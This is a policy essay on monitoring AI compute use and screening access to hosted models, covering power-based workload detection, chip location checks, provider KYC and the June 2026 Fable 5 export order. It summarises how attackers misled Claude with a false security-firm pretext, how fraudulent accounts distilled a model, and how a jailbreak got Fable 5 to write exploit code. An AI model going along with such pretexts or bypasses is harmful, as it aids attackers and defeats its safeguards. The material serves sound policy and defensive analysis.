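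Recognising a particular network from readings like these is still impressive, and most monitoring proposals need less detail. But identifying the network does not establish what it is being used for. The most common network in the collection, with 1,431 jobs, was U-Net, which can outline tumours, roads or ships in images.

Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert used one power sensor to monitor a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020). They ran 12 programs that imitate common scientific codes, 50 times each, and trained software to recognise them. At best, 97 per cent of the software's identifications of a given program were correct, and it found 95 per cent of that program's runs. Accuracy varied with the program and with how busy the rack was.

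Copos and Peisert wanted to help computing centres catch misuse, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a publicly funded supercomputer. Monitoring suits that problem well because the centre forbids mining for any purpose, so it only has to recognise the program.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software could tell when a chip was training a model. They took nine standard readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip during 867 training runs, 352 serving runs and 185 runs of other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The software classified 30-second stretches correctly 98.2 per cent of the time, with false alarms on about 3 per cent of the stretches without training. On ordinary work, it was more than 99 per cent accurate with types of chip that were new to it. Taking the readings does not noticeably slow the customer's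 work, whereas an earlier method based on detailed profiling made jobs take at least 13 times as long.

A tenant that rents a bare machine may control the software that reports these readings, and an outside inspector may not trust the operator's readings either. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided both problems by clamping a probe around the power supply cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models not used to develop it. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise, because the chip draws less power while it waits for its memory. A few months earlier, Ansari had complained that no published study gave error rates for detecting training from power. This study does, but only for one chip in a test setting, not for a data centre with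 thousands.

A different approach is to learn only what the declared work looks like and flag anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026, preprint of 24 November) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was serving a model or sitting idle. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. All of the AI jobs used one small model. The method also needs a complete and honest initial recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor may miss forbidden training without any sign of failure.

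No study has yet shown any of these methods to be reliable against users who disguise their work. Errors also matter when users disguise nothing, especially if forbidden jobs are rare. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

The larger difficulty for the ship case is that none of the recent experiments tried to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one that involves almost the same computation. The ship team would have permission to train, so its monitor would have to make that distinction. The experiments grew out of proposals to limit the training of very large models, where any training on a chip can be a violation.

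### Checks built into the chip

A seller cannot observe a chip after delivery, so some proposals would use the chip itself to provide evidence, most simply of its location. In the preferred method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, as the Greek news site Liberal.gr (2025) explains. This method is preferred to GPS because people can fake GPS signals and data-centre walls often block them.

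Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Stockholm within 6 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Stockholm and could be in Oslo but not in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because network delays can slow the reply of a nearby chip. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer in its place.

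In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. US law did not yet require such monitoring. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The bill would require the Commerce Department to mandate location checks for export-controlled advanced chips, and chip makers to report credible information about diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It was still a bill in November, according to t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026).

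Location checks would help to find smuggled hardware, which occasional inspections often miss, but they would not help much to determine what the hardware is used for. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. He also thinks that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and would expose chips to spoofing and attack. His point about use is stronger because it would hold even if the tracking worked perfectly. For example, a Chinese company that rents chips in Norway would pass any location check because the chips are in Norway.

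On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and memory traffic, but Ansari regards them as weak evidence against a dishonest owner. The counters' designers meant them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware.

Researchers have proposed stronger designs. One would scatter small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works and that only a new licence can top up. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Scattering the blocks provides redundancy but leaves each one physically exposed, while the enclosure is easier to protect but creates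 a single point of failure.

Neither design is close to use. In April 2026 Ansari reported that no working prototypes of on-chip metering existed, and cited an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. He also found that none of the United States, the EU and Britain had set up an independent technical way to verify the computing figures that developers report.

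Washington has considered a looser form of monitoring by manufacturers. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relies on a Reuters report, describes an unfinished draft under which even orders of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence. A small order could avoid the licence requirement if the manufacturer monitored the chips and prevented the buyer from linking them into a cluster. This restriction would limit what the buyer could train, whatever its intentions.

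A working meter would let officials apply something like ChangHee Kim's compute quota to chips a customer owns. The meter would still measure only how much compute was used, so a navy and a port that used the same number of operations would get the same reading.

### Two ship detectors side by side

Suppose two tenants of a Norwegian data centre each train a ship detector, one for a rescue service and the other to find targets for a navy. Both start with the same open image model, use the same number of satellite pictures, and rent 64 H100s for a week.

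| Evidence | Detector for rescue | Detector for targeting | Does the operator normally see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10,752 | 10,752 | Yes |
| Processor and memory use | Typical of training an image model | The same | Yes, if it collects the readings |
| Network traffic during training | Regular exchanges between machines | The same | Yes |
| Power draw | Typical of training | The same | Yes |
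| Labels | "Vessel" | "Frigate", "destroyer", "tanker" and others | No |
| Training pictures | Many small boats and rough seas | Many warships and naval bases | No |
| Final customer | A rescue centre | A missile unit | Only if the tenant names it |

The labels matter greatly to a detector's purpose but have almost no effect on its computation. In a typical detector, the last layer might combine 256 features into a score for each label, so each label adds 257 numbers to the model, one for each feature plus a constant. Using 20 labels instead of one adds about 4,900 numbers. In a model with 50 million, that is a change of one part in 10,000, far too small for a power meter to detect. The content of the pictures has even less effect, because the chip does the same arithmetic on a picture of a destroyer as on one of a fishing boat.

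The two might look different later if the data centre also ran the finished detectors. A navy might search one strait day and night, while a rescue service might search mainly after distress calls. But a port monitoring its queue would also work day and night, and a rescue service might patrol a dangerous route continuously. To tell these uses apart, the operator would need to know where the satellite took the pictures, and that information is in the customer's data.

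Filling in the row for the final customer requires returning to evidence of ownership and affiliation. A KYC check might find that the second tenant works for the navy, and the operator would then have little need for power readings. If the tenant is a general remote-sensing company, neither the check nor the technical signals show who the final customer is.

### The price of looking at the data

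Operators could learn more by reading customers' code and data, but customers have good reasons to object. The first is that they could lose trade secrets. Several large cloud companies develop AI models themselves or work closely with developers, so a customer might be showing its methods to a competitor. The labels and the choice of training pictures are the best evidence of purpose, but they can also be the most valuable part of a small company's work.

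Privacy is a separate problem, since the data may concern people who never agreed to an inspection. A rescue service's records could include the names and locations of people in distress. European data protection law restricts how providers handle such records, and a provider operating in several countries may face conflicting duties.

Foreign customers may also worry that an American operator will pass what it learns to the US government. If they leave for a provider that monitors less, the American operator loses their revenue and can no longer see their activity. Egan and Heim's objection to a blanket ban on Chinese customers applies less strongly here, because intrusive inspection could drive away some of the same customers.

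One response is to look at the data only when less intrusive evidence gives a reason to. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no code, training data or model weights. Under the procedure of Heim and colleagues, an operator could compare such readings with the customer's declaration and ask for an explanation only when they conflict. Detailed records could stay confidential unless an investigation or a court case required them. This protects most customers most of the time, but the operator would rarely question the targeting team, because its readings match its declaration that it is training a ship detector.

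Confidential computing, in which the customer runs its program in a sealed part of the hardware that the operator cannot read, could go further. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program, and the customer can use such statements to prove particular facts about the job without revealing everything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising but said it needed more technical work before customers could prove detailed facts about their code or training data.

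For the ship team, an independent expert, bound to secrecy, might examine the training pictures and confirm that their only label is "vessel". The expert would then record a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. When the training starts, the sealed hardware would check that the files match the fingerprint and sign a statement confirming it. The operator would learn, without seeing any pictures, that the team used the approved data.

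This would make the condition on labels much easier to enforce than it is in a university's own machine room. But it would require experts whom both sides trust, and those experts might disagree about borderline data, such as a large collection of pictures from a harbour shared by ferries and warships. If operators adopted the sealed hardware without the signed statements, they would know less about their customers than they do now.

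A signed statement can only cover precisely defined facts. It can cover "the only label is 'vessel'" but not "this model is for civilian use", which depends on what people do with the model after the rental ends. The rescue team could prove which labels it had used in Norway, but not that nobody would later add "frigate" on another machine.

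## Screening the users of hosted models and the outside evaluators

The provider of a hosted model can sometimes tell whether a customer has labelled its pictures "vessel" or "destroyer", which a data centre operator normally cannot. If the ship team asks a model to write instructions for the students who label its images, the provider receives the list of labels as part of the request. The provider may also receive the team's code, sample pictures and a paragraph about the grant, because people explain their work to a model to get better answers.

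### What a provider can and cannot see

Because a provider can record every exchange, it can also compare requests across weeks and accounts. Forty accounts that share a payment card and each ask for a different part of the same program are stronger grounds for suspicion than one question about noise in radar images. These comparisons require the provider to keep the data for a while, which many business customers dislike. When the US developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this carried "real costs" with customers.

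The provider still does not see the project in which its answers are used. Most of the help a naval contractor would want is ordinary engineering, such as fixing a training script or shrinking a detector to run on a small processor. The contractor can keep its pictures of warships on its own machines and ask only for general code.

Many users also reach a model through another company's product. A software company connects its product to the model through an API, an interface for requests from other programs, so the model's provider may see only one corporate account for thousands of users. Examples in a National Law Review commentary (2026) include sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a model automatically. In those cases, only the company in the middle might know who the users are.

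### Country lists, ownership and identity

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The companies enforce the lists by checking IP addresses, phone numbers and billing details, which suggest where a user is but not the user's nationality or employer. A user in Shanghai can appear to be in Tokyo by routing traffic through a server there.

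Until September 2025, a Chinese company could use Claude openly through a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic then barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. It argued that governments could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to build competing models. This reasoning is close to BIS's, but Anthropic's rule is a contract term, so a customer that breaks it loses its account, whereas an exporter that breaks BIS's rules can face prosecution.

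It is harder to check who owns a customer of a hosted model than a customer of a data centre. An operator that rents out 1,000 chips has time to ask for company accounts before signing. A model provider may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom sign up in a minute with an email address and a card.

Some providers ask for identity documents, but only for certain services. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document from a supported country before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. The check links the account to a real person, but it doesn't show who pays that person or who will get the results.

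Under these rules, neither a Chinese university nor a Brazilian subsidiary majority-owned by a Chinese shipping company could use Claude for the ship detector. A Brazilian university could, and ownership would not bar a Brazilian company that builds targeting systems, although that company would still have to comply with Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop weapons.

### Declared use and vetted access

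Users of hosted models often declare their purpose in the prompt itself, where they can lie without penalty. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were carrying out defensive tests. This false declaration helped them for a time, but Anthropic detected them from their behaviour in September and banned the accounts. Outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust because Anthropic published little of the technical evidence behind it.

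OpenAI also publishes reports on the accounts it bans. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Some of the banned users, whom it linked to Chinese government bodies, had made their purpose plain by asking for help designing systems to monitor social media. Threat reports cover only the users a provider caught, so they can't be used to estimate how many others successfully disguise their projects.

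Cybersecurity is the hardest case for a test of activity, because repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems called classifiers read the conversation and stop the model from answering if the task looks harmful. The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities that could serve defence or attack, and some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate honest users.

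The classifiers can work without knowing the user's intent because they refuse defenders and attackers alike. This also blocks legitimate defensive work, so providers have set up separate programmes for defenders. Anthropic released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5, but only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. In both programmes, the provider relies on who the user is when it cannot judge intent from the request.

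Vetting of this kind is much more reliable than relying on what a user says in a prompt. A bank's security team has an employer, a reputation and systems it clearly needs to defend. But vetting favours large, well-known organisations, and a hospital in São Paulo with two technicians may need the help more than a bank does. It also does little to stop an approved employee from passing answers to someone else.

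The ship team would probably never encounter any of this screening, because providers designed their strictest filters around cyberattacks and biological weapons. A request for code that finds ships in pictures resembles neither.

### Copying through many accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objected that these companies had used Claude without permission, from a country it does not serve, through accounts that hid their identity.

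Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would be unremarkable for a single software developer, but the accounts stood out because they behaved alike. Anthropic said it had tied them to the three companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It said some of the technical details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

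The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation that it trained on OpenAI's models. In material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025, it said that the base model's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages happened to contain text from OpenAI's models. That reply concerns a different model and provider, so it does not settle Anthropic's claim.

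Anthropic's evidence seems strong, but the company competes with the firms it accused and did not publish the underlying records. DeepSeek accounted for under 1 per cent of the alleged copying, and a commercial customer could easily send the 150,000 requests attributed to it while testing a product. The case against MiniMax rests on a much larger number of requests.

Two other American companies made similar claims that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy US models through disguised routes, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

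If Anthropic is right, its country list did not keep these companies out, and Anthropic caught them by comparing accounts. Copying is unusually easy to find this way because a developer needs a very large number of answers to train a model. A naval contractor that wanted help with a targeting program might need a few hundred answers over several months, and its requests would look like any engineer's.

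### The June 2026 order

The US government first applied a nationality test to a hosted model in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. BIS uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and it does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first.

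Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

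On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, which exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so their access now depended on their employer rather than their nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

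#### What officials said

Lutnick did not explain in the first letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

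Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had made its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications jointly with BIS, but they had not done so for this order, and Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require it.

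When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred in a post to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In exchange, Anthropic had promised to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

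#### What Anthropic said

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

Anthropic's account of 30 June was fuller and slightly less reassuring. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found the technique. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

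Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

#### What nobody has published

The government has not released the Amazon researchers' report or any evaluation of its own that supports the order. Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked for such material in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also offered to hold a classified meeting, so secrecy alone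 need not have prevented an answer.

Sacks and Anthropic may well have been describing the same demonstration. Code that exploits one known flaw can reasonably be called both a working attack and a routine exercise for a security engineer. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence on which description fits better, and it favours the company. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Outsiders would need the Amazon report to repeat the comparison.

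#### A weakness in the safeguards, a test of nationality

The stated concern was that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which has little to do with nationality. An American criminal could type the same prompt as a Russian intelligence officer, but the order as written left the American's access in place. It would have cut off a Canadian engineer using the model to repair her employer's software. It also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom, Rozenshtein suggests, the company might have needed to fix the problem.

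There is a better case for the order than this suggests. Foreign intelligence services would be among the most dangerous users of a real jailbreak, and they could easily have evaded a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone by working through people in friendly countries. The government also had few other ways to act within a day. Export law gives BIS power over foreign access, but the United States has no general law that lets officials recall an AI model from domestic users. Officials may have used nationality as the test simply because export law was the only power they could use quickly.

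The result was still effectively a recall, because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the others. Its customers would also have had difficulty doing so. The National Law Review commentary advised companies to find every internal tool and automated workflow that might send a foreign employee's request to the restricted models. A company with an office in Boston and a few French engineers would have had to check each one.

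The dispute ended without a working nationality check for the public. Anthropic changed what Fable 5 would answer for all users, and Lutnick then dropped the nationality test. This suggests that testing for activity suited the problem better than testing for nationality, although it does not show that the new classifier was necessary.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect some of Anthropic's staff and hardly any of its customers.

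It is less certain that the EAR covers a model's outputs. Under the EAR, information necessary to develop or use a controlled item is "technology", and a model's instructions for an attack tool might qualify. Lutnick did not rely on this argument and restricted the models as a whole, including their answers to questions unrelated to controlled items.

The legal case is weakest for access. The deemed-export rule applies only if the provider "releases" technology to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

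The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a patient user can copy a model by questioning it. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the EAR does not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as a deemed export. This comparison is persuasive for a person who asks a few questions but less so for a company that sends 13 million, although the June order did not distinguish between the two.

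Lutnick's other grounds were also unusual. He cited a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence, which applies to listed countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use.

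Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later. BIS's November rule on remote access avoids the question by requiring a licence for the chips rather than the service. But BIS has not given up the method. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government before releasing a model.

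### The removed control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights only of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even at full speed, the ship team's 1,000 chips would need more than three years to perform that many operations.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, whatever their size. Requiring a licence for these models would have achieved little, because a foreign buyer who was refused could download a better open model. The exemption would have covered more closed models each time a developer released a stronger open one.

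Holland & Knight notes that when BIS removed the control in November 2026, it also removed a companion rule that extended the control to some weights produced abroad. Exporters must still check for forbidden users and uses, but no category of the EAR now specifically covers advanced weights. US rules on exporting a model's weights are therefore looser in this respect than the rules on chatting with the model briefly were.

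The tests in this section cannot be applied once a developer has published a model's weights, because users don't have to open an account or explain a project, and the developer doesn't receive their prompts. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) leaves open models outside the control for the same practical reason, that nobody can contain their distribution after publication. Any ministry, including a defence ministry, can download an open model without telling anyone. Anyone can judge how a model might be used only before its release, when the developer has to consider every possible user at once.

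### Outside evaluators

An evaluator's prompts resemble an attacker's, so a developer has to judge evaluators almost entirely by who they are and what they have promised. Government institutes usually get access through agreements with the developers. In August 2024, the US body now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered testing before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, a foreign government agency from the American standpoint, also tests American models before release. No general law required the companies to give either body access. The British government vets the institute's staff, and the developer decides which model they may use, for how long and with which safeguards. Private evaluators have no government to vouch for them, so the developer relies on their reputation and a contract.

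An outside evaluator normally tests a model by sending requests to the developer's servers, without receiving a copy of the weights. It keeps its results, which may include successful attacks, but the contract often restricts what it may publish. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, said it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Such restrictions protect trade secrets and keep attack methods from spreading, but they also give the developer some control over whether unfavourable findings are published.

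The US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic claimed only that government officials had helped to test the model. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes it as "reviewed and cleared" by the government, but the United States had no formal clearance process. The testers could not guarantee that no bypass existed, and the Amazon researchers soon found one.

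Three days after the launch, the order treated the British testers like any other foreigners. Under its terms, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them test the repaired safeguards, even though they had helped test the originals. CAISI did test the repaired safeguards. The exemption of 26 June does not seem to have helped the British institute, since Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations and was still trying to restore access for its international partners on 30 June.

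Excluding a foreign institute can also deprive Washington of useful information. The four members of Congress had asked whether other models shared the worrying capability, and an evaluator that tests several companies' models is well placed to answer. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites the UK institute's results from a multi-step simulated cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results suggest that Anthropic was not the only company whose models had this capability.

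Axios reports that the shutdown also weakened some allies' cyber defences and left them uncertain about future access. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some Europeans feared that Washington had shown it could switch off their AI at will. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026), a commentary by a European law professor, rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally.

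He is probably right about the motive, since American users lost the models too. The Commission's concern fits the later stages better. The original order treated a British evaluator and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, and when officials began to restore access on 26 June, they started with organisations in the United States.

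## Keeping access open unless a specific harm is shown

Lutnick's order of June 2026 barred the British evaluators from Fable 5, though nobody had accused them of anything. Some people see this as the normal result of screening, in which suppliers demand proof of innocence from everyone and mostly turn away harmless users. They would reverse the burden of proof, so that an official who wanted to refuse the ship team its 1,000 chips would have to name the damage the team might do and give some evidence.

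Scientists, chip vendors, the Chinese government and some scholars of international relations argue that access should stay open unless a specific harm is shown, but their reasons are not very consistent with one another.

### Scientists and the 1985 directive

Scientists who defend openness argue that a country gains more from open research than it loses to rivals. When anyone can read a result, other laboratories check it and build on it, and the country with the best laboratories is usually in a good position to use it. A rival can read the same paper but still needs engineers, factories and money to make a weapon from it. Restrictions also drive away foreign students and partners who do much of the research.

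The US government accepted this argument during the Cold War. In 1982 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether scientific information needed tighter control. The panel, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open publication.

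President Reagan relied on that finding in NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If federally funded research is dangerous, the funding agency should classify it (make it officially secret), and it must consider this before awarding the grant. If the agency does not classify the research, it may not restrict how scientists do the work or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

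The rule makes officials decide whether a project warrants classification. Classification is expensive and keeps most scientists out of a project, so an agency is unlikely to use it on a vague worry. Researchers also know before they start whether their work is restricted.

The exception for statutes is broad, though, because export control laws are statutes and Congress can always pass more. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and the accompanying memorandum to cabinet officers.

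Since 2021 American policy has moved far from the directive without repealing it. In January 2021 President Trump directed agencies, in memorandum NSPM-33, to standardise researchers' disclosures and to require research security programmes at large institutions. In 2022 Congress barred participants in malign talent programmes from federal research awards. The Pentagon's grant matrix followed, and then the university audits of August 2026. These measures apply to unclassified research, which Reagan's rule left unrestricted. They mostly concern who the researchers are, whereas his rule concerned what the research contained. Several carry out acts of Congress, so they arguably fit the directive's exception for statutes. BIS still exempts fundamental research. An American scientist can therefore publish almost as freely as in 1985, but has much less freedom to choose colleagues and funders.

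Like the BIS exemption, the directive covers information, so it does not help much with a request for 1,000 processors. Corson's panel was studying the Soviet Union, which sent few students to American laboratories. China has sent hundreds of thousands, so the panel's finding about universities may not apply to China.

### Vendors, Beijing and the security dilemma

Chip vendors and their allies in government want the world to depend on American technology. Foreign sales pay for the next generation of chips, and developers who learn American software tend to stay with it. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". That month, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems.

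*AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank in Washington, makes a more careful version of this case. It proposes restricting core models, or uses with a "specific, identifiable security risk" such as targeting systems, and leaving ordinary commercial products alone. It illustrates the danger of broad wording with face recognition, which shops and airports use but which can also track people in a war zone. It also predicts that controls on cloud computing would make universities apply for licences for their foreign students.

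This argument may be right even though vendors have an obvious interest in it. A bigger difficulty is that dependence on American chips is useful to Washington partly because Washington could cut off the supply. The case for selling chips now therefore rests on the power to refuse later, which is not what scientists mean by openness. Whether Chinese customers would otherwise buy Chinese chips is a separate factual question.

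China calls the controls discriminatory. In December 2022 it challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization, where the United States replied that trade judges should not rule on national security. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". *Pentagon's 'national security' audit deadline for US universities* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, objects to the "overstretching of the concept of national security" and complains that Washington now polices ordinary academic ties.

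This objection is somewhat persuasive against the headquarters test, because a Chinese port authority fails that test whatever it does with the chips. It is much less persuasive against end-use checks, because China runs such checks itself and bans dual-use exports to American military users.

Some scholars worry that refusing access could backfire. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how steps that one state takes to protect itself can make another feel less safe. A Chinese university that cannot get chips for a port model may conclude that Washington wants to hold back China's economy as well as its navy. Officials in Beijing then have a better argument for tying civilian laboratories to the armed forces, which is what Washington feared in the first place. This mechanism is plausible but hard to test, and it cannot explain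 the origin of military-civil fusion, which China adopted years before the 2022 chip controls.

### The China Initiative

Critics of screening mainly cite the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It set out to stop the theft of technology for China's benefit, but prosecutors increasingly turned to "research integrity" cases, in which an academic had allegedly hidden a Chinese post, grant or bank account.

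The results of the China Initiative are hard to count. AAJA Voices, a student journalism project, cites a December 2021 analysis by MIT Technology Review that found 77 cases with at least 150 defendants. About three quarters of the cases had not produced a conviction, but this is not a failure rate because some were still open. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) gives the Justice Department's figures for academic institutions: 12 prosecutions and four people convicted by September 2021. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* puts the number of academic scientists charged at about two dozen.

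The totals differ partly because the department never kept a stable list. According to *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the advocacy group APA Justice, the department removed at least 20 cases from its website in November 2021, including several that had ended in dismissal or acquittal.

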